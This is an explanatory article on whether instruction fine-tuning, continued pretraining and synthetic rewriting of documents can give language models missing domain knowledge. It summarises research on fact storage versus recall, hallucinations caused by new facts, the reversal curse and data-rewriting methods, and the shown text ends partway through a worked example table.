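# Can instruction fine-tuning and curated data close domain knowledge gaps in large language models?

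## What is a domain knowledge gap, and how can one be closed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the predictions fit a very large body of text. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without a document to consult.

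Large language models know some subjects better than others. A model that answers questions well on popular history or a common programming language may do much worse on the dosing rules for a rare disease or on one company's products. A domain knowledge gap is the shortfall between what a model can do in a field and what people who work in that field need from it. The usual remedy is further training on examples or documents from the field, but whether that can work depends a good deal on what is missing.

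### What can be missing

The simplest domain knowledge gap is a fact missing from the model's training text. For example, if a manufacturer's maintenance manual has never left the firm, no prompt will get a general model to retrieve the tightening torque the manual gives for a certain bolt. Events that happen after the training text ends create the same kind of gap. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) built more than 10,000 questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024 and used them to test models whose training text ended before that year.

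A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly name the club when asked where Oasis first played, but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In the paper's title, empty shelves are facts the model never stored, and lost keys are facts it stored but cannot recall.

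To test storage and recall separately, the researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the key name or date, and had it fill in the rest or answer a question in the same context, without step-by-step reasoning. The model had to be right in more than half of its attempts. For recall, it had to pass four ordinary questions without the passage, two in each direction of the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models (the most capable general models of their date), had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they could not recall 25–33%. Across the models in the study, reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly.

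Part of the gap between these figures comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four. Wikipedia is also a staple of training text, so near-complete storage of its facts is weak evidence about the literature of a narrow trade. The gap between storage and recall still seems real, because a quite different method also finds it. In the experiments of *Inside-Out* (2025), a model could rank the right answer above every wrong candidate and yet fail to produce it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses an even simpler probe, in which the experimenter supplies only the first piece of the answer and the model has to complete it.

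The remaining kind of gap is in judgment and has little to do with facts. An experienced underwriter reads an insurance application and sees that one odd entry matters and four others do not. She has seldom had reason to write down the rule she uses, and perhaps could not, so the text that models train on contains her decisions at best and hardly ever the rule itself. Much clinical, legal and editorial work is like this. The method of Calderon and colleagues requires a short answer with one correct form, so it cannot detect such a gap, and a list of facts cannot close it.

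### How a model is made

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; in English a token averages about three quarters of a word.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the loss

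loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gave to xₜ, the token that actually followed. Grammar alone will not bring this number down very far. To predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is", a model needs the fact. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which describes its family of open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), credits pretraining with most of a model's knowledge.

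*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports token counts for every training stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on 5.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.4 trillion words, then continued with "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens of better text chosen from a pool of 2 trillion. This work of filtering, de-duplicating, selecting and rewriting text is called data curation, and it matters at every stage. It increasingly includes generating text with models, which wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining text.

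At this point the model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains it on pairs of a request and a good answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million such pairs for their reasoning models. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses 9.01 million pairs, totaling 44.5 billion tokens. People wrote few of these answers. For Olmo 3, two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated a large share of them.

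In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a checker scores them. The K2 Team had its model attempt each task between 8 and 128 times, depending on the subject. Each attempt with score r then received the value

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training made the above-average attempts more likely and the rest less so. The checker may be a program that compares a result with a known solution, or a second model that grades a report against written criteria. This stage needs surprisingly few tasks: 5,600 for office documents and spreadsheets, 7,500 for reasoning problems.

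*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical training sequence: pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, mid-training, an extension to longer documents, instruction fine-tuning, training on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning. The order can vary. The K2 Team trained its largest model with reinforcement learning before the last round of fine-tuning.

Whatever the order, pretraining takes far more text than the stages that follow it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives totals for Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, a small open model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports that FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google, was tuned for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total.

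| Model | Pretraining and mid-training | Later stages | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | 2.49 trillion tokens | 0.25 billion tokens | 10,000 to 1 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 11.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 300 to 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | 6.1 trillion | 45 billion | 135 to 1 |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | 17 trillion | 330 billion (fine-tuning only) | 50 to 1 |

The counts are not perfectly comparable, because FLAN's includes repeats and SmolLM3's does not, but it is clear enough that the later stages have grown enormously and are still a small fraction of the whole. A single organisation's training set is usually far smaller still. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each come to five million tokens, less than one for every million tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining.

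A small dataset that comes last in training and covers a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour in that subject a good deal, so token counts do not translate directly into influence. They do help explain why few organisations can afford to train a model from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pretraining and mid-training for their 32-billion-weight model and about 9 days on everything after, using a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. They put the total cost at $2.75 million. Few hospitals or law firms will spend that much, so they start from somebody else's model, called the base model. This is often an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and train it further.

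### Ways of closing a gap

The most familiar way to close a domain knowledge gap is instruction fine-tuning, which trains the model on a few thousand questions that practitioners ask, paired with answers that experts approve. Continued pretraining needs no questions because it applies the next-token loss to the field's running text, such as textbooks, case reports or manuals. Yang and colleagues tried both on the same 2024 events, using Wikipedia text in 1,000-token chunks for continued pretraining and multiple-choice questions about the events for fine-tuning.

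Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score attempts, but the model has to succeed at least some of the time. The K2 Team discards any task on which all attempts get the same score, because equal scores give no basis for preferring one attempt over another. A model that never saw the bolt's torque would fail every time, barring a lucky guess, and learn nothing. This method is better suited to the underwriter's judgement, but somebody must still turn her standard into criteria that a grader can apply, which she finds hard to do.

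Retrieval gives the model documents when it answers a question, without changing its weights. In Yang and colleagues' version, a program cuts the documents into overlapping chunks and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the program finds the 20 chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's, a second model re-ranks them, and the best four go into the prompt ahead of the question. The firm can add a page of the manual to the store without retraining the model, so retrieval is the main alternative to training when the model is missing a document.

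The last option is to wait for a larger or newer general model. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more facts, though size alone does not necessarily improve recall. Waiting requires no engineering work and may well fill gaps in knowledge of published medicine or law, but it will not supply knowledge found only in one firm's private papers.

Based on their diagnosis, Calderon and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, addressing missing facts with bigger models or wider pretraining data, and recall failures with work in the stages after pretraining. This is a sensible reading of their measurements, but they measured finished models, so only training experiments can confirm it.

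Full-weight training adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. For a matrix with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs, the correction has r × (d₁ + d₂) trainable numbers instead of d₁ × d₂, where the rank r is small. Yang and colleagues used rank 16 on two matrices in each layer, which in a model such as Llama 2 7B means about 8 million trainable numbers and about 7 billion frozen ones.

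### How to measure a gain

A closed-book test asks a model questions without giving it any document that contains the answer, so it measures parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in the model's weights. Other tests supply the relevant passage or let the model search for it, and measure how well the model uses that information. Training can raise one score without changing the other. Which score matters depends on the application. For example, a clinician's assistant with access to the guidelines has little need to recall them from memory.

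A model's closed-book score can rise even if the model hasn't gained knowledge. Yang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs teaches facts and the answer format together, which makes the two effects hard to separate. One safeguard is to compare the fine-tuned model with a base model given a good prompt that includes a few worked examples. Scores can also rise because of contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. To detect it, Ettinger and colleagues searched their fine-tuning data for runs of eight consecutive tokens that also appeared in a test question. They generally removed any training example that matched at least half of the question's runs.

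Whether a gap has closed also depends on the baseline. Suppose a team takes an open-weight model that scores 50% on a legal test and trains it to 65%, while the best general model available that month scores 75% with no legal training. The specialised model has gained 15 points over its base, so the training worked. But it is still 10 points behind the frontier model, and a law firm that can use either has no reason to choose it. Conversely, a company that fine-tunes a frontier model from 78% to 79% has barely improved on its base but has the best score available.

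Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparison with the base model isolates the effect of the training, so it can answer the scientific question of what fine-tuning adds. Comparison with the best general model shows a buyer whether the effort was worthwhile. The date of that comparison matters a great deal, because a new general model may come out during a year-long project. Cost and confidentiality also affect which model a buyer should compare against. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company should compare its model with the best one it could run on its own machines.

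### Where the hope came from

The idea that a modest set of expert examples could turn a general model into a specialist grew out of two projects, neither of which aimed to produce specialists. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, trained a model with 137 billion weights on all but one cluster, and tested it on the remaining one. An improvement there would mean the model had learned something about following instructions in general.

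InstructGPT followed about six months later. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. The contractors also ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. They then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Human raters preferred a small model trained this way to an untuned model more than 100 times its size.

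Instruction fine-tuning can turn a text predictor into a usable assistant with 13,000 demonstrations, and LIMA, a 2023 experiment with only 1,000 chosen examples, suggested that even fewer might be enough. A few thousand demonstrations from cardiologists or tax lawyers might similarly give the assistant their expertise, provided that pretraining has already put most of that expertise in place, as it largely has for helpfulness. This is plausible for a recall failure, where the model learned a fact in pretraining but does not produce it when asked. If pretraining did not supply the fact, as with the torque in the manufacturer's manual, the model would have to learn it from the fine-tuning examples themselves.

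## Can instruction fine-tuning teach a model new facts?

A manufacturer could put the torque for its bolt into a fine-tuning set as a question and an answer, and the training would push the model towards the right number. But each such example also rewards the model for a confident answer that nothing in its weights supports. Several researchers suspected that training on many of these examples would teach a model to guess in general, and so to produce more hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

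### How new facts disturb old ones

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on short questions about real people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". The questions came from EntityQuestions, a public dataset of question-and-answer pairs made from Wikidata entries. The test was closed-book, and the researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the test questions. The models could not have learned the test answers during fine-tuning, so a tuned model that scored lower than another was making worse use of what it had learned in pretraining.

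Before training, the team tested which facts the model already knew. They wrote ten prompts for each question, each starting with four solved questions of the same type. For each prompt, the model answered once by taking the most probable token at every step (the "greedy" answer) and sixteen more times with some randomness. The team then sorted each fact into one of four grades based on which of its 170 answers were correct.

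| Grade | What the 170 answers show | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one random answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
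| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The label "Unknown" seems accurate for the bottom grade. When the team later trained models on each grade separately, none answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

They then built training sets of 6,142 pairs each, varying the share of Unknown facts from none to all, and trained for up to 50 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the set. The model fitted Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. When its score on separate development questions peaked, after five to ten epochs, it answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a few of the Unknown ones. At that point, a model trained without the Unknown examples scored nearly the same. The Unknown examples lowered the score later, as training continued and the model fitted them too. After 50 epochs it reproduced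 every training answer, and its test score had fallen furthest where the share of Unknown facts was largest.

A simple equation describes the relationship:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts fitted ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts fitted ÷ all training facts).

It accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy across the runs. Take a training set that is half known and half Unknown, and suppose that early on the model has fitted 90% of the known facts and 10% of the Unknown ones. Those are 45% and 5% of the whole set, so the equation predicts 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, the prediction is 36.9 + 3.7 − 4.2 = 36.4%. Finishing the job costs 3.4 points. The real run with this mixture scored 43.0% at its best and 38.8% after 50 epochs, so the equation is a few points low but about right on the size of the fall. (All these scores look poor partly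 because a third of the test questions were themselves Unknown.)

The average understates how much accuracy can fall on facts the model already knew well. When a model was trained only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. The damage also extended to seven kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who founded an organisation, where the two coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs.

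### Guessing or forgetting?

Because the damage extended across subjects, Gekhman and colleagues leaned towards the view that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. The competing explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones. Two later studies allow a closer look.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested which knowledge suffers when a model is fine-tuned on new facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught 2,000 of these biographies to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, through continued pretraining, with each biography reworded up to 50 times. They used half of those 2,000 people as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model when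 fine-tuning began. Each fine-tuning variant covered all four kinds of fact but used the new people for only one kind.

Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years and from 44.2% to 17.9% for universities. On the other three kinds it changed by about three points at most. Accuracy on real Wikidata questions, which had nothing to do with the invented people, fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. For the same share of new facts, the damage was much worse when the team deleted the known examples of that kind than when they kept them. This is a concern for specialist training sets, in which a whole category of facts, such as one firm's torque values, is likely to be new.

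The loss of accuracy depended more on a question's wording than on its meaning. Training on reasoning questions that contained new facts lowered accuracy on that question type by 25.6%. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with nearly the same wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. Dang and colleagues attribute this to attention, which determines how much weight a model gives each earlier word when it predicts the next one. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding phrasing.

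Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that the damage is a form of forgetting. They fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy did not drop when they left the Unknown facts out of the training data.

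Another experiment tested whether the harm came from learning to guess or from forgetting. The team invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had plausible names such as Bergadena, spliced from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the harm came from learning to guess, both sets should have done equal damage, since every one of these facts was new. The model learned both sets perfectly. Its score on real facts it had known fell by 39 points after training on a million name-like places, but never by more than four points after training on codes, at any scale. In a further run with 10,000 places, the team mixed code fragments into the names. The loss grew from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more like real ones.

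Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a table of associations. Each subject x has an internal vector kₓ, its key, and each possible answer y has an output vector u_y. When the model learns a new fact with subject j and answer a, the score of answer y for an old subject h changes by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which for vectors of length one measures how nearly they point the same way. The last factor is the similarity between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes "Greece" up as an answer for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. The same lesson about Loc_fcfb46ee barely touches Milan. Over many new facts, the risk to an old one grows with their number times the average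 squared similarity, which is why a million codes did less damage than ten thousand plausible names.

This is good evidence that guessing is not the full explanation, but it does not fit perfectly with the finding about wording. Both sets of invented places appeared in the same kind of question, so if shared phrasing alone spread the damage, the codes should have been as harmful as the names. Overlap in phrasing and overlap in names probably both matter. Dang and colleagues gave all their invented people human names, so their design could not reveal the effect of the name itself. If Kaplan and colleagues are right, a parts list with arbitrary serial numbers should be safer to teach than a catalogue of new drugs whose names resemble old ones, but this inference still needs testing on real documents.

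### Teaching new facts at a lower price

Stopping training early protects the old facts, but mainly because the model has not yet learned the new ones. Freezing part of the network has the same drawback. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. That suits a team that only wants to change the model's output format.

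To get both, they used self-distillation, in which a model learns to stay close to an earlier copy of itself. They trained for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and continued on the full mixture with

loss = next-token loss + λ × (divergence between the model's output probabilities and the frozen copy's),

with λ set to 1. The fall in accuracy on old facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as under ordinary fine-tuning, within 1.5 points. Methods that restrain the weights and leave the outputs free, LoRA among them, did far worse, leaving accuracy on old facts at 78–84% against 91% for self-distillation.

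Fine-tuning sets used in practice seldom contain such a high proportion of new facts. In training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy only 2.6 points below that of the untuned model, so the risk for a team training a general assistant is lower than in the laboratory experiments.

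Dang and colleagues offer an easier remedy, which is to change the order of the training data. They trained a model on new facts first and on a batch of known facts, 20% of the data, last. Its accuracy on old facts was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and well above that of a model trained on the same examples shuffled together. Even a final batch of 5% helped considerably. The test questions were about people who did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the final batch cannot have retaught those facts. They must have remained in the weights, and training on the new facts had blocked the model from recalling them. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading word for at least part of the loss in accuracy.

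Expert answers are usually paragraphs long, and a single paragraph may mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) sorted such claims individually. For 3,468 ordinary assistant examples, a stronger model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The untuned base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got a correct answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. By this measure, about a fifth of the factual claims were unknown to the model. The stronger model then rewrote each answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

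Fine-tuning on the rewritten data made the model's claims much more accurate but led it to refuse many more requests. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model with ordinary fine-tuning made claims of which 36.0% agreed with Wikipedia. With the rewritten data, 56.2% agreed, but the model declined 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, while the number of unsupported claims, calculated from the percentages, fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The model trained on the rewritten data is probably the better choice for readers who will act on its answers without checking them. On a broader set of 500 subjects, about half of them without a Wikipedia page, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, with 55 refusals.

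A simpler fix, replacing the human-written training answers with the base model's own, did not help at all (34.0% on the biographies), presumably because it trains the model on its own mistakes. Removing only some of the unknown claims did not help much either. When Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the training answers, 51.8% of biography claims were correct with all claims known, 39.5% with half known and 39.1% with none. This is hard to reconcile with Gekhman and colleagues' linear relationship, in which removing each unknown fact should bring some gain. Each version of the data also contained the same 302 refusals, and a model may be able to learn when to refuse only if all the answers it sees stay within what it knows.

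Gekhman and colleagues had already found the same trade-off on a smaller scale. When they relabelled the Unknown half of a training set with "I don't know", the model declined to answer 41% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right. That amounted to about 36% of all questions, down from 43.0% under ordinary training.

One way around the trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness is to keep doubtful claims in the training answers and label them. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) scored each claim by how much probability the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned to it relative to contradictory alternatives, and treated the most uncertain quarter as doubtful. Deleting those claims made the tuned model more truthful but less helpful. So they kept the answers whole and appended a list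 of the doubtful claims, which taught the model to end its own answers with such a list.

The answers kept their quality, and the lists matched the model's own uncertainty moderately well, usually with 59–72% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But the lists were little better than chance at identifying false claims, with 50.5–54.7% accuracy. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty score would have reached only about 62%. Labels based on a model's confidence can't catch false claims that the model is sure of.

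### Drawing out what is already stored

Another view is that fine-tuning mainly improves recall of facts stored during pretraining, and that adding new facts is secondary. Gekhman and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of this by training separate models on facts from a single grade of knownness. The model trained on MaybeKnown facts did better overall than the one trained on HighlyKnown facts, scoring 43.6% against 40.5%. On MaybeKnown test questions it scored 69.9% against 60.1%. None of those test facts appeared in training, so the ten-point gain must come from better use of what the model already knew. The gain was much smaller for facts the model recalled less reliably, with scores of 12.1% against 9.0% on WeaklyKnown questions.

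How much stored knowledge there is to recover depends on the model. Calderon and colleagues, who measured storage and recall separately, found that storage failures in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Very small models mostly lack the facts, and better recall cannot supply them. The strongest models mostly fail at recall instead, especially on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could state 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning first, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Specialist knowledge is mostly obscure in this sense, so strong models may have a good deal of it to recover.

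Fine-tuning can improve a model's style in ways that people mistake for better knowledge. In 2023, many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that they nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did the same in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In side-by-side comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's output as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data did not. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, and the raters mostly lacked the expertise or time to notice that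 the content was wrong.

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. The team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs modelled on one factual test, Natural Questions, and a model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. The 6,000 pairs can hardly have contained most of the answers, so the gain probably came from better recall and from learning to give short answers in the expected form. Although these models are long obsolete, non-expert ratings are still a weak measure, especially in specialist fields, where fewer raters can spot an error.

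### Facts that work in only one direction

A model may be able to recall a fact learned from fine-tuning only in the order the training text stated it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts taught with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and zero in reverse, where it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts stated in both orders did not help. Models easily reversed a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores.

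The team saw a similar pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the celebrity first and how often it put the parent first.

Later work has qualified the reversal curse result without overturning it. The training objective is one cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored zero, and that a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on every text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. The gap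 on Wikipedia facts is modest in recent frontier models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse, and that letting it reason first cut the difference from nine points to two.

Berglund and colleagues found that a model taught a fact in only one order cannot recall it in the other, which is known as the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the curse is a failure of recall, because models can pick out the right answer to a reversed question when it appears among four options. But a model that stores facts in only one direction could also pass that test, because it can check each option in the forward direction (did Oasis play its first gig at the Boardwalk?). Reasoning may help for the same reason, by letting the model propose candidates and check them. Well-known facts also appear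 in pretraining text in both orders, while facts in a firm's private data will not unless somebody writes them that way. The original finding still stands for ordinary fine-tuning.

### What this means for each kind of gap

Fine-tuning teaches facts that were missing from pretraining by memorisation. By the end of training, Kaplan and colleagues' model could answer about 95% of the 8,000 new questions it had trained on. Learning these facts doesn't teach the model other unknown facts, so each one needs its own examples, in both directions and preferably in several phrasings. A manufacturer with a few thousand torque values could do this, using self-distillation or finishing with a batch of facts the model already knew to protect its earlier knowledge. For the whole literature of a field, the list of questions would be impractically long, and continued pretraining on the documents themselves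 is a more natural approach to try.

Instruction fine-tuning has the strongest evidence for helping models recall facts they already store. The most useful training examples seem to be facts the model gets right some of the time, which can be found just by asking the base model the same question repeatedly. Having the model reason before answering also recovers many stored facts without new training data, but it takes more computation per answer.

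These experiments reveal little about judgement because most of them score short answers or single claims. Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers and the model Wu and colleagues used as a judge did rate whole answers, but for general quality and helpfulness, not expert judgement. The attention-only result is mildly encouraging because it shows that a model can learn how to respond almost separately from learning new facts, and the underwriter's skill is largely a way of responding. But the crowd workers' ratings are a reason for caution. A model tuned on the underwriter's decisions may reproduce the way she writes up a refusal long before it can tell which odd entry matters, and only other underwriters are likely to notice the difference.

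## Can further training on a field's own documents add the missing knowledge?

Continued pretraining trains a model on whole documents, such as a manufacturer's manual, so nobody has to write a question for every detail. But it works badly on small collections of documents if they are used as they are. Most of the progress since 2023 has come from rewriting the documents before training on them.

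### From documents to a trained model

In continued pretraining, a team starts from an open-weight model and converts the field's documents to plain text, removing duplicates, page headers and other unwanted text. It joins the documents end to end, with a special marker between them, and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, typically a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. It then trains the model on these pieces with the same loss as in pretraining. Most teams add replay data, general text meant to keep the model from losing its other abilities. Afterwards they fine-tune the model on instructions, as after ordinary pretraining.

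How well further training adds knowledge depends on how often the documents repeat each fact. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) lists eight earlier projects in medicine, law, mathematics, science and code, which trained on between 14.9 billion and 620 billion tokens. In a corpus of that size, hundreds of textbooks and papers restate the same fact in different words. One firm's manuals may total a million tokens and state most facts only once.

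### Why a model can recite a fact and fail to use it

Seeing a fact stated in one way is seldom enough for a model to answer questions about it, even if the model sees that statement many times. The clearest demonstration is *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them with the same kinds of question about the other half. The models had seen biographies of this second half but no questions about them, so a right answer meant that they had drawn the fact from the text.

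With one biography per person, the model learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always appeared directly after the name. The score did not improve with a larger model, 1,350 passes over the text or any of a wide range of fine-tuning settings, but it did improve when the text was more varied.

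| What the model trained on | Questions answered about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography each, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography each, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five different sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. For the model trained on one version of each biography, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. For the model trained on five shuffled versions, accuracy was almost perfect right after the person's name.

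The next-token loss explains the difference. It trains the model to predict each token from all the text before it, so if the text never varies, the model can predict a fact from any detail that comes earlier. It may learn that somebody born on 2 October 1996, who grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT, works at Meta. The model can then recite the biography, but a question that supplies only the name lacks the details it relies on. When the sentences come in varying orders, the name is the only clue that always precedes the fact, so the model learns to associate the fact with the name.

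These models were tiny and trained only on biographies, so their near-total failure may overstate the problem for a model pretrained on web text, which already describes many people in varied forms. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that this variety helps, because when they varied the biographies of only some people, recall improved for the others too. Still, they cite a later experiment on the pretrained Llama 7B that found the same pattern. These results also explain why Dang and colleagues reworded their invented biographies so many times.

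Mixing questions about half of the people into the training text from the start also helped, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even with one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that it is often too late to add either the rewording or the questions at fine-tuning.

### Turning one paragraph into many

Synthetic rewriting applies this lesson to real documents by having a model restate each one in many forms. For example, an invented manual might contain this paragraph: "Six M10 bolts hold the K40 pump housing. Tighten them to 48 newton-metres in a star pattern. Pumps built before 2019 have a cork gasket; on these, stop at 35." A model might rewrite it as the following training texts.

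| Form | Training text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | On a K40, tighten the six M10 housing bolts in a star pattern, to 35 newton-metres if the pump predates 2019 and to 48 otherwise. |
| Reversed question | Which pump's housing bolts take 48 newton-metres? The K40's, on units built in 2019 or later. |
| Link between two items | The K40's gasket and its bolt torque go together. A cork gasket means 35 newton-metres, and the later type means 48. |
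| Lesson | Before you tighten a K40 housing, find out when the pump was built. The year tells you which gasket it has, and the gasket tells you where to stop. |
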